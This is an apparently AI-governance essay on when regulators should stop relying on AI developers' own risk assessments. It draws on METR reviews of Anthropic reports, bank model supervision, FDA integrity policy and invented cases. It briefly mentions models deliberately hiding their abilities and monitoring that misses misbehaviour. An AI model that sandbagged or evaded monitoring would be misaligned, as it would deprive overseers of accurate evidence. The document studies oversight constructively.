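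METR reached a similar verdict on the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, after reading a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one. But METR considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, and a regulator deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

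*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published for METR in October, examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developer's wishes. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

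A regulator should be most concerned that a method might give a reassuring result whether the risk was low or high, because such a result is no evidence that the risk is low. The argument that a model poses little risk because its abilities are limited may also not hold for the next model.

The unredacted report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the published text could therefore have been too confident in that monitoring.

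Jurkovic and colleagues still had narrow access. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could examine the reasoning, but they couldn't tell from the report alone whether Anthropic had copied the numbers correctly or overlooked something. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic used its August report to disclose an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, and retrospectively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". A reviewer of the earlier report would have needed to inspect the classifiers to find the gap.

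Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. If a company did veto a review, however, outsiders would not know unless the reviewer was free to mention it.

METR had broader access for two documents it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic let METR publish this unwelcome finding, which is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't using its redaction rights to suppress criticism.

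METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Other experts might therefore interpret the evidence differently if they could see it.

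Heavy redaction is avoidable. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. A one-sentence statement like this lets readers know whether the published evidence is roughly complete.

### Whether an uncheckable result deserves any weight

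Someone might argue that a regulator should ignore any result that nobody outside the company can check. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A reassuring result is evidence only if the developer would have been less likely to report it had the model been dangerous.
2. A developer has an interest in reporting reassuring results, so its word alone doesn't show this.
3. Only an outside check could show it.
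4. Nobody outside can check the result.
5. So the result deserves no weight.

The first premise is sound, and a little arithmetic shows what follows from it. Imagine a regulator who thinks it equally likely that a model is above or below its threshold. A developer that reported "below" whatever its tests found would leave those odds where they were. But if it would report "below" for 95 per cent of models that really are below and 40 per cent of those that are above, the chance that this model is above falls from 50 per cent to about 30:

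$$\frac{0.40}{0.40+0.95}\approx 0.30$$

The second premise is therefore too strong. A conflict of interest makes a false reassurance more likely, but fines for false statements, staff who might speak out and the risk to the company's reputation make one less likely. A result nobody can check may deserve little weight, but it would deserve none only if the developer were just as likely to report it for a dangerous model as for a safe one.

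The credibility of an unchecked result also depends on whether it favors the company reporting it. Anthropic had little to gain from admitting the eleven-month gap in its classifiers, so that admission is credible without a check. High scores are harder to judge because they may bring extra restrictions but also attract customers and investors, as a record score on FrontierMath might.

The obvious reply to the third premise is that a trusted party can check a result without publishing the details. If that party would catch half of the wrong reports and never reject a right one, its approval lowers the regulator's 30 per cent to about 17. If it would catch none of the wrong reports, the figure stays at 30 per cent after approval.

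The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, has suggested who should see what. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers:

- **Public:** the research question, the general method, which models were tested, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- **Trusted networks,** such as government agencies and vetted researchers: the full threat scenario, the detailed method and how testers enhanced the model.
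- **Private,** for the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies: specific weaknesses in the model, training data and private test questions.

The tiers are preliminary, and the companies whose results are at issue helped draw them up. But even under the industry's own scheme, the public should get the general method and the limitations as well as a result such as "30 per cent, below threshold". The scheme is less helpful on elicitation. Many of the experts consulted wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model, but the experts did not all agree, so the Forum put those details in the middle tier. It suggests that developers could still publish how much effort they made, such as the hours spent.

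The Forum also reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Details of how a model failed are less useful to an attacker than details of how it succeeded, and outsiders need the details to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. If that's right, a developer has the least reason for secrecy when it reports a score below the threshold, which is also when it most wants a regulator to rely on the score. The exception is a near miss, because the prompts that got a model to 45 per cent might help someone else get it to 50.

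Developers also give reasons other than hazard for withholding evidence. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That could be a genuine safety concern, since faster rivals might take greater risks, but a company protecting a commercial lead would say the same. Anthropic withheld some details from the August report to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data, where a future model might learn them. Neither reason prevents a developer from showing the evidence to a regulator that can keep it confidential. So the fourth premise, that nobody outside can check, is often true of the public, but developers can choose whether to let a regulator check.

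If outsiders rely on a trusted evaluator to check results for them, the evaluator becomes the weak point. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The objection about revocation would apply equally to evaluators placed inside the company.

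METR's published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. They don't resolve the objection about authority, because a reviewer that needs a company's permission can lose access after one harsh report. METR has also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in each of these reviews so far, so nobody knows whether it would have caught a wrong one or how it would have acted if it had.

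In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on one of METR's investigations, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could judge for themselves what the evidence means. Rival companies could copy methods that work, and other scientists could tell competent investigators from lenient ones. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. The November assessment, published six weeks after her essay, shows how extensive they can be.

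Her distinction between facts and judgements is useful even when the evidence has to stay secret. A reviewer with access to the invented developer's systems could attest that its staff tested the right checkpoint, gave it five attempts at each of the 40 networks and counted 12 successes. Another competent reviewer with the same access should agree, so a regulator can give that statement considerable weight. Competent reviewers could differ on whether a ten-point margin is enough, so the regulator should ask for the reasons behind that judgement, or for a second reviewer with no ties to the first.

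## How bank and drug regulators treat changed or unreliable methods

Bank supervisors and drug regulators have relied on firms' own evidence for decades. A large bank may use its own model to calculate how much capital it needs, and a drug company runs or pays for the trials that determine whether its drug is approved. Both have had to decide what to do when a firm changes its method, or when the method or the firm turns out to be unreliable.

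### Banks that measure their own risk

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses. Regulators set the minimum as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more. The bank can take the weights from a standard formula or use an internal model, its own statistical method for estimating, for example, how many borrowers will default and how much it will lose when they do.

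The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. According to the ECB (2021), a bank's use of an internal model depends on initial approval, followed by inspections and continuous monitoring. The bank has much the same conflict of interest as an AI developer. If its model produces a lower risk estimate, the bank needs less capital and can lend more with the same money.

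### Which changes need permission

Banks revise these models constantly, and EU law sorts the revisions by how much they matter. These are the main criteria for credit risk in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014):

| What the bank must do | Fall in risk-weighted assets | Examples that qualify whatever their size |
|---|---|---|
| Get approval first | 1.5% or more across the whole group, or 15% or more on the loans the model covers | A new definition of default, or a new basic method of estimating losses |
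| Give two months' notice | 5% or more on the loans the model covers | A new data source, or new rules for overriding the model |
| Report it afterwards, at least once a year | Any other change | |

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, €20 billion of which come from its mortgage model. If a revised model lowers the mortgage figure to €18.8 billion, that figure falls by 6 per cent and the bank's total by 1.2 per cent, so the bank only has to give notice. If the revised model lowers the mortgage figure to €18.4 billion, the bank's total falls by 1.6 per cent and the bank needs approval.

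To calculate these percentages, the bank has to apply the old and new methods to the same loans at the same date. This is a bridge test, which the bank has to run before it knows which category the change belongs in. If an exact calculation isn't feasible, it may use a representative sample.

The regulation forbids banks from splitting one large change into several small ones to avoid the approval threshold. If a change's category is unclear, it goes in the strictest one that might apply. An application for approval must include the reason for the change, its measured effect, the bank's own independent review and the model's version numbers. Banks also need approval to change how they check a model if the new checks alter their view of its accuracy.

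For credit risk, only a fall in risk-weighted assets counts towards the numerical thresholds, which makes sense if the aim is to stop banks from holding too little capital. For market risk, the danger of losses on traded investments, the thresholds count movements in both directions. A change needs approval if it moves one of the model's risk figures by at least 10 per cent, or if it moves that figure by at least 1 per cent and the bank's total by at least 5 per cent. An AI regulator tracking a trend across models would also need to count movements in both directions, because a change in method that raises scores disturbs the trend as much as one that lowers them.

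In March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, proposed to cut the number of model changes that need approval. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) explains that applications had strained supervisors' resources, delayed improvements to the models, and taken up time that supervisors wanted for investigating problems they had found themselves.

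The draft keeps the numerical thresholds for changes to a model, but far fewer changes would need approval whatever their effect. Replacing a simple linear model with a neural network still would, as would switching from the bank's own default records to outside ratings. A bank would have to give notice before making its checks clearly more lenient, for instance by dropping a test without replacing it, but could report stricter checks afterwards. The EBA also specifies that similar modifications count as one change, except those phased in over more than a year under a plan the supervisor has seen.

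The draft still needed the European Commission's endorsement, and in July 2026 the existing regulation, last amended in 2015, remained in force. The ECB is simplifying its own approval process alongside the EBA's revision. Supervisors with ten years' experience of these rules have therefore concluded that they were requiring approval too often. Their experience is relevant to any proposal that an AI regulator approve every change to a test.

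### Counting the days when the forecast failed

Supervisors can check a bank's market-risk model against its actual results. Each day the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 per cent of days. Over a year of about 250 trading days, losses should therefore exceed an accurate model's forecast on two or three days. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standard for bank capital, sorts banks into three zones by the number of days on which losses exceeded the forecast. That number determines a multiplier that the bank applies to its model's capital figure.

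The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind the zones. The last two columns below compare an accurate model with one whose losses exceed the forecast on 2 per cent of days, twice as often as they should:

| Zone | Days over the forecast | Multiplier | Extra capital compared with green | Chance for an accurate model | Chance for the faulty model |
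|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | None | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 13–28% | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 33% | 0.03% | 3.0% |

If the model's figure is €100 million before the multiplier, the bank needs €150 million in capital in the green zone, €170 million after five bad days and €200 million after ten. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically and may ban the model.

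The committee chose three zones because no single cut-off works well. A limit of five days would wrongly reject about one accurate model in nine and still pass 44 per cent of models that are wrong twice as often as they should be. A limit of ten would almost never reject an accurate model, but it would pass 97 per cent of those faulty models. So in the amber zone the supervisor normally raises the bank's capital requirement, but the committee wants the bank to have a chance to present more information about its model first. At five days in 250, or 2 per cent, the multiplier rises from 1.50 to 1.70. This is an increase of about 13 per cent, the amount by which the forecast would have to rise to bring the rate back to 1 per cent if losses followed a normal distribution.

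If the bank can't produce either the forecast or the profit-and-loss figure for a day, that day counts as a failure, so a bank can't avoid a failure by losing the record. It must also document and explain every exception.

Each trading desk faces its own tests. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 per cent level has to use the standard formula. So does a desk whose risk model tracks its daily profits and losses too loosely, because the model may have left out something important. A desk that fails the second test can return to its own model only once its results are back in the green zone and it has met the limits on exceptions for the past 12 months. Other desks can keep using their models in the meantime, as long as qualifying desks account for at least a tenth of the bank's market-risk capital.

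Banks in the EU have been using an older version of the test. The new market-risk requirements were postponed to 1 January 2027 (European Commission, 2026), and the Commission adopted further targeted amendments in June (A&O Shearman, *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks*, 2026). Separate rules for changes to the new models again divide changes into those that need approval and those that need notice (Regulation Tomorrow, *Commission Delegated Regulation on RTS specifying the conditions for assessing the materiality*, 2025).

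### What the ECB found when it inspected the models

Supervisors can use backtesting to detect that something may be wrong with a model, but usually not to identify the problem. In 2016 the ECB launched a review to identify such problems, and it later sent teams into the banks. *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) covers 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, all of models the banks were already using or wanted to change. The teams recorded more than 5,800 findings and rated about 30 per cent of them as severe.

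Some faults came from simple calculations. To estimate how often borrowers default in the long run, a bank should calculate the default rate for each year and average those rates. Several banks had instead added up the defaults from all years and divided by the total number of borrowers. In the ECB's worked example, a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its yearly default rate falls from 5.0 to 2.3 per cent. The correct average is 3.1 per cent, but the banks' method gives 2.7 per cent because the recent years, which have lower default rates, also have more borrowers and so count for more.

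Banks had also defined the "99th percentile" loss, the loss exceeded on 1 per cent of days, in different ways. With 250 days of data, it falls around the second or third worst loss, and each bank has to choose a rule for exactly where. Of the 31 banks with market-risk models, eight used a definition that produced lower capital requirements than the simple one in the ECB's guide, and eight used a more cautious one. AI developers' scores have the same problem when one developer counts the best of five attempts and another the best of twelve.

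The ECB let banks keep using internal models, but with conditions. It could order a bank to complete its documentation, to either justify or change a method, or to change it outright. Most orders allowed at least a year. Where a fault was making capital too low, the ECB imposed a "limitation", such as an add-on or a minimum value, until the bank had fixed the fault. Of 253 decisions, 74 per cent contained at least one limitation. A bank that ignored its conditions could lose permission to use the model.

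The ECB estimated that these limitations, together with the model changes it approved during the review, would add about €275 billion to risk-weighted assets, or 12 per cent of the total for the models it had inspected. The banks' main capital ratios fell by 0.71 percentage points on average. Supervisors had already approved these models and banks had their own staff to check them, so approval and internal review had together missed a great deal. The ECB attributes some of the findings to unclear rules and to national supervisors interpreting them differently, so banks' bias in their own favour does not explain all of the problems.

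### SR 11-7 no longer stands

SR 11-7, the April 2011 US guidance on how banks should test and challenge their models, is no longer in force, though writers on AI governance often recommend it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The other two federal banking agencies joined in issuing the new text, and FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that the agencies rescinded the earlier guidance.

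The new version keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which experts criticise a model and have enough independence and standing in the bank to get it changed. But the Federal Reserve says that ignoring the guidance won't by itself lead supervisors to criticise a bank, although they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Anyone looking for a template for AI can still borrow its principles, but can't present it as a binding standard or as one that the agencies apply to generative or agentic AI.

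### When the FDA stops reviewing a company's data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a company's data on a new drug rather than repeating the trials. It inspects some of the sites that produced the data and has to trust most of the others. In the late 1980s, it learned that several generic drug makers had submitted false data or bribed its reviewers. It responded in 1991 with what it now calls the Application Integrity Policy.

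The FDA can invoke the policy when it finds a pattern of wrongful acts that raises a significant question about the reliability of a company's data. Fraud, bribery and false statements about important facts qualify. A pattern of errors caused by incompetence, negligence or poor procedures can also qualify, so the FDA doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive it.

Once the FDA invokes the policy, it stops the scientific review of the affected applications and instead assesses whether their data are valid. It can make an exception when public health requires one. It can also limit the policy to one site, as it did in 2009 after finding falsified data from the Indian company Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib.

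To regain the FDA's trust, a company must cooperate with the investigation and remove the people involved from any role where they could affect the data. It must also conduct a credible internal review, ordinarily with an outside consultant, to find every other instance of the problem. The company then commits in writing to a plan for correcting the causes, and the FDA inspects to see whether the plan has worked. Redoing the one bad study is not enough, because the FDA also doubts everything else the company has submitted.

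The FDA can also reject a laboratory's work without invoking the policy against the drug companies that hired it. In June 2024 it announced that it would not accept studies from Synapse Labs in Pune, India, because of concerns about data integrity. Generic drug makers had paid Synapse to show that their products reached the bloodstream in the same way as the original medicines, and they had to repeat the studies elsewhere. Generics already approved based on Synapse's work kept their approval, but the FDA downgraded their rating and no longer recommended them as automatic substitutes for the originals.

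Many of those companies had presumably done nothing wrong. The same could happen in AI, where a few outside evaluators test models for several developers. If one of them proved unreliable, a regulator would have to reconsider every assessment that relied on its work.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Banks, drug companies and AI developers all produce the evidence their regulators depend on, and all gain if it looks good. The effect of a change in a bank's method can be measured by applying the old and new methods to the same loans, before anyone argues about whether the change matters. The same approach can be applied to AI models. The ECB's experience also gives reason to doubt that a developer's internal review would catch most faults in its own tests.

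Backtesting works poorly for catastrophic AI risks. A bank finds out every trading day whether its losses exceeded the forecast, so its supervisor gets about 250 results a year. Catastrophes caused by AI are hopefully far too rare to test forecasts this way, and each failure in the backtest would itself be a catastrophe. To be 95 per cent confident that a kind of model causes a catastrophe less than once in a hundred years of use, a regulator would need about 300 model-years without one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

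A regulator could still backtest a developer's smaller predictions. The hypothetical developer from earlier allowed ten percentage points for tools built after release. A year later, the regulator could rerun the test with the new tools and see whether ten was enough. If developers made 20 such forecasts, each with 90 per cent confidence, about two should fail. Five or more failures would be a reason to distrust the margins, because that would happen only about 4 per cent of the time if the confidence was justified and the forecasts were independent. This would check forecasts of what models can do, but not forecasts of how much harm follows.

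Banking has a closer parallel in loans to large companies and other banks, which rarely default. Lenders have few defaults of their own to learn from, so they have to use other people's data or rely on judgement. In 96 per cent of its investigations of lenders' models for these loans, the ECB found severe faults in the estimates of default or loss. It often couldn't work out how much difference the faults made, and in those cases it generally imposed minimum values from a simpler approach that regulators had already defined.

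An AI regulator has no such values to impose. When a bank's model fails, the supervisor can require the bank to return to the standard formula, which may be crude but gives an answer the same day. The generic drug makers could take their samples to another laboratory because the study they needed was routine. But there is no agreed standard test for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If a regulator stops relying on a developer's assessment, it has to find another evaluator, restrict the model or go without an answer. Which it should choose depends on [the kind of failing](#).

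AI also has no equivalent of risk-weighted assets, a single quantity that can express the effect of every change. A threshold of 1.5 per cent works for banks because the effects of a new definition of default and a new data source can both be measured in euros of capital. There is no common unit for the effects of a harder answer format in a virology test and a larger token budget in a hacking test. The nearest substitute is to ask whether the change could move a model across a capability threshold.

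Bank and drug regulators, unlike the EU's AI Office, also have to give approval before a bank can use an internal model or a company can sell a new drug, so they can hold up either one just by stopping their review. The AI Office doesn't license models before release. If it stopped reviewing a developer's report, the model would stay on sale until the Office used its powers to demand information or order corrective measures.

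The other difficulty is the time allowed for repairs. The ECB gave banks between 12 and 18 months to comply with more than 40 per cent of its orders, and longer for about a third. Mortgage models stay in use long enough for these deadlines to be reasonable, but an AI developer given 18 months to repair a test would probably replace the model, and perhaps the test, well before the deadline.

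## Which failings should end a regulator's reliance

A regulator can stop relying on a developer's assessment without proving that the model is dangerous or that anyone lied. Reliance makes sense only if the assessment would probably have revealed a danger if one existed. Some failings remove the regulator's reason to believe this, and the regulator then usually has a better option than continuing to rely on the assessment. Each part of this argument faces a serious objection.

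### Whether the assessment would have revealed a danger

The idea comes from the philosophy of science. Mayo (2018) argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have found flaws in the claim if there were any.

A claim can be true and still badly tested. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on a staff survey. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey's most important question asked 16 employees whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent, so even 16 reassuring answers couldn't show that the risk was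 very low.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, but would probably have disagreed with it if Anthropic's evidence had been all it had. A regulator can likewise accept a developer's conclusion without relying on the developer's grounds for it.

This standard requires only a probability that an assessment would reveal a danger, and how high that probability must be depends on what is at stake. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test can put an upper limit on a model's abilities, then no assessment is certain to reveal a danger. A regulator would have to stop relying on all assessments for that reason only if the standard required certainty.

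Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is above its threshold. Extra protections would cost €30 million, and would prevent an average of €1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. Skipping them is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 3 per cent. A good assessment might report "below threshold" for 95 per cent of the models that really are below it and 5 per cent of those that are above. A weak one might do so for 95 per cent and 40 per cent. After a reassuring report, the chance that the model is above the threshold is:

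$$\text{good: }\frac{0.2\times0.05}{0.2\times0.05+0.8\times0.95}\approx 1.3\%\qquad\text{weak: }\frac{0.2\times0.40}{0.2\times0.40+0.8\times0.95}\approx 9.5\%$$

The weak assessment halves the risk, so it is worth something, but it can't justify skipping the protections.

Nobody can measure these rates exactly. For misuse by people, a regulator could estimate them, for example from how often later testers found an ability that a developer had missed. For a model that might deliberately hide what it can do, even a rough estimate may be impossible. In that case, Barnett and Thiergart have the stronger argument, and low scores alone shouldn't reassure anyone.

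### Failings that take the reason away

A developer might object, often correctly, that a fault in its method doesn't show that the test would have missed a danger. For example, a misprinted score or a new grader that moves results by one point leaves the test about as good at catching a dangerous model as before.

Other faults make a test much worse at detecting dangerous abilities without any sign of it in the score. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) warns that researchers who run many tests or pick out favourable data will often report an effect that isn't real. Most researchers hope to find an effect, but a developer testing for a dangerous ability usually hopes to find nothing, so the same habits would hide a real ability.

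In the invented example, the developer tests its model on 40 networks, with a threshold of 50 per cent and a ten-point safety margin, so the model passes if it breaks into 15 networks or fewer. A model with an even chance of breaking into each network is well over that limit, but would still pass about 8 per cent of the time. If the developer ran the whole test five times and reported only the lowest score, the model would pass about 33 per cent of the time, and the regulator would see the same table row as if the test had been run once.

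Making developers announce their methods in advance has limited value. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) argues that announcing a method doesn't help readers judge how severe a test was if the researchers may then depart from that method. AI testers will sometimes need to change their plans because software breaks and models behave unexpectedly. The regulator therefore needs a record of what they ran as well as what they planned.

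### What the regulator can do instead

Even a poor assessment contains some information, so a regulator might do better to discount it than to stop relying on it. Discounting is the right response if the size of the fault is known, but otherwise the regulator has no way to choose the discount.

A regulator that withdraws its reliance on an assessment stops accepting the results as a reason to let a model go without extra protections. It treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold until better evidence arrives, but it can still use the results to decide what to investigate.

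Withdrawing reliance isn't always the better choice. If a dangerous release would cause €200 million of harm instead of €1 billion, the €30 million of protections would be worth buying only if the chance of danger was above 15 per cent. The weak assessment, at 9.5 per cent, would be good enough. The case for withdrawal is therefore strongest where the possible harm is very large compared with the cost of precautions, as it is for biological weapons.

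### When a failing is material

A failing is material if correcting it could change a decision that rests on the assessment. METR grades problems in a similar way. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant issue adds real uncertainty without changing it, and a critical issue is likely to change it. METR found no critical issues in Anthropic's February report, but it might have graded some as critical without outside evidence. The same fault can be material for one regulator but not for another with better evidence from elsewhere.

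"Could change" is a lower bar than "is likely to change", and the regulator needs the lower bar because the size of a fault is often unknown until somebody corrects it. The regulator can apply the largest plausible correction and see whether the model crosses the threshold. It should also add faults together, because two six-point errors in the same test would each look harmless to a developer with a ten-point margin, but together they could exceed it.

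A material failing is worse when a model is close to a threshold, because a small fault could change the conclusion about whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic's models are an example, since METR thought it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold by July 2026.

An error in the developer's favour deserves more suspicion than one against it. In Anthropic's staff survey, five employees first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic asked them to clarify, and afterwards reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, and graded the issue as minor. But a developer that double-checks only the unwelcome answers will correct mistakes that overstate the risk but leave those that understate it.

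Repeated errors in the developer's favour strengthen the suspicion that they are not honest mistakes. If honest mistakes are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, five of them would all favour the developer about 3 per cent of the time.

Concealment is worse than error because it stops others from correcting the error. Before its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic changed two of its thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons, and gave each change its own heading. A disclosed change may still be bad, but readers know to examine it. Refusing to correct a known error is also serious, because the developer has decided to let people rely on it.

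Whether the developer meant to mislead matters more for penalties than for reliance. Deliberate deception deserves more punishment than an honest mistake, and fines are better at deterring it. But a test cut from five attempts to three will miss the same dangerous models whether an executive ordered the cut or an engineer copied the wrong settings file. Intent does affect how far the regulator should trust the developer's other results, because an executive willing to hide one bad result may have hidden several, while the engineer's mistake may have affected only one test.

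### A graded scale of responses

The scale below is new. It doesn't come from any law, code or earlier proposal, and no regulator uses it.

| Response | When it fits | What restores normal reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The method or result is unclear | A full answer, backed by records |
| Correction | The developer described something wrongly, but the decision would stand | A dated public correction that gives the effect on the score |
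| Rerun | The fault could change the decision, and repeating the test would settle it | A new result from the declared method, with an outsider watching or repeating a sample |
| Added safety margin | Nobody can fix the fault soon, but its effect has a credible upper limit | A bridge test or better test that makes the extra margin unnecessary |
| Loss of reliance in one risk area | Nobody can put a limit on the effect, or the developer refuses a correction or check | A repaired test, some of whose results an outside evaluator has reproduced |
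| Full withdrawal | The developer concealed a material failing, or the same failing runs through several risk areas | An outside investigation of the cause, a review of the developer's other assessments, and a period of independent testing |

A regulator can start on any row of the table. It should choose the mildest response that restores its reason to think the assessment would have revealed a danger. It should also set a deadline, because leaving a question unanswered for six months amounts to refusing to answer it.

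Whether a failing in one risk area should affect reliance on tests in others depends on its cause. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that an independent verifier's findings should apply to a defined service, not to a developer or model family in general. That supports withdrawing reliance on a developer's hacking tests while still accepting its biology tests. But if both sets of tests used the same broken scaffold or had the same careless reviewer, the regulator has equal reason to doubt both.

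### How the scale compares with published proposals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much outsiders can trust an audit's conclusions. At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and accept most of the company's statements without checking them. At level 2, they spend months, interview staff, and reproduce a sample of the company's own tests. At levels 3 and 4, they monitor the company continuously and look for deception.

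These levels measure how thoroughly someone has checked a developer, while the graded scale sets out what to do when a check goes badly. Together they show how hard it would be to restore reliance. A level 1 audit couldn't restore it after a material failing, because the auditors would probably miss an ability that takes skilled elicitation to bring out. Level 2 would suit an honest mistake, since its auditors can catch sloppy testing and cherry-picked results. It wouldn't be enough after deliberate concealment, because they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought that levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible, so a developer that a regulator had caught hiding results might have no quick way to regain the regulator's reliance, even if it sincerely reformed.

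Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit's conclusion lapse automatically when something it depends on changes, such as the model version. Reliance could then end without anyone being at fault. They admit there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a lapse.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a stricter approach. Developers would publish the assumptions behind their tests, such as that the test tasks adequately represent the dangerous ones and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Outside experts would review the reasons given for each assumption. If a developer didn't list its assumptions or gave inadequate reasons for them, regulators could require it to stop development.

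This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows most about the tests. But Barnett and Thiergart think that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, so a regulator that applied their rule strictly might have to halt most frontier development immediately. Some people would welcome that, but a regulator without a mandate for it could still require the list and use the graded scale to respond to each weak assumption in proportion to its effect. METR tried something milder with GPT-5. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading.

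Like *Declare and Justify*, *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a blunt trigger. A regulator could suspend or revoke a system's certificate if evidence turned out to be inaccurate or incomplete. Almost every long model report contains some inaccuracy, so such a rule needs a materiality test to be workable.

The closest match to the graded scale comes from a different field. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, write about AI systems that make claims about people, such as job applicants. If the evidence for a claim is insufficient, they would narrow its use or withhold reliance. If the evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails, they would suspend the affected reliance and reconsider past decisions. AI regulators should reconsider past decisions too. If a developer has been running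 a faulty test for a year, the regulator must re-examine every model that the test helped to clear.

### Four invented cases

Suppose a developer reports that two virologists graded every answer in its biology test, when in fact the graders were one virologist and a language model. The developer notices the error ten days after release, publishes a correction and has a second virologist grade the answers. The score rises from 41 to 42 per cent, still below the threshold of 60. A correction is enough here, and normal reliance can resume the same day. METR (2026) treated Anthropic's miscounted survey answer similarly, dropping its complaint from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to fix the wording.

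Another developer finds that its newest model passes every task in its test of automated AI research. It drops the test and asks 20 of its researchers whether the model could replace them. All of them say no. Repeating the survey with the same people would show the regulator little beyond whether their answers were consistent. The regulator can't add a margin either, because there is no score. It should first ask who took part, how long they had used the model and how the developer worded the questions. The developer could improve the survey as METR suggested to Anthropic, by asking more people, using neutral wording and including an option for a chance below 1 per cent. If an outside evaluator's tests support the developer's conclusion, the regulator can rely on those tests. If no other evidence supports it, the regulator should stop relying on the developer's assessment of this one risk,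 even though nobody has behaved badly.

In a harder case, the developer with the 40 networks gives its next model three attempts at each network instead of the five its last model had, and the model report doesn't mention the change. The model breaks into 15 networks, or 37.5 per cent. Adding the safety margin of 10 percentage points brings the score to 47.5, just under the threshold of 50. With five attempts, the score before the margin would have been about 54 per cent if the networks were equally hard, but still 37.5 per cent if the model can only ever break into the same 15.

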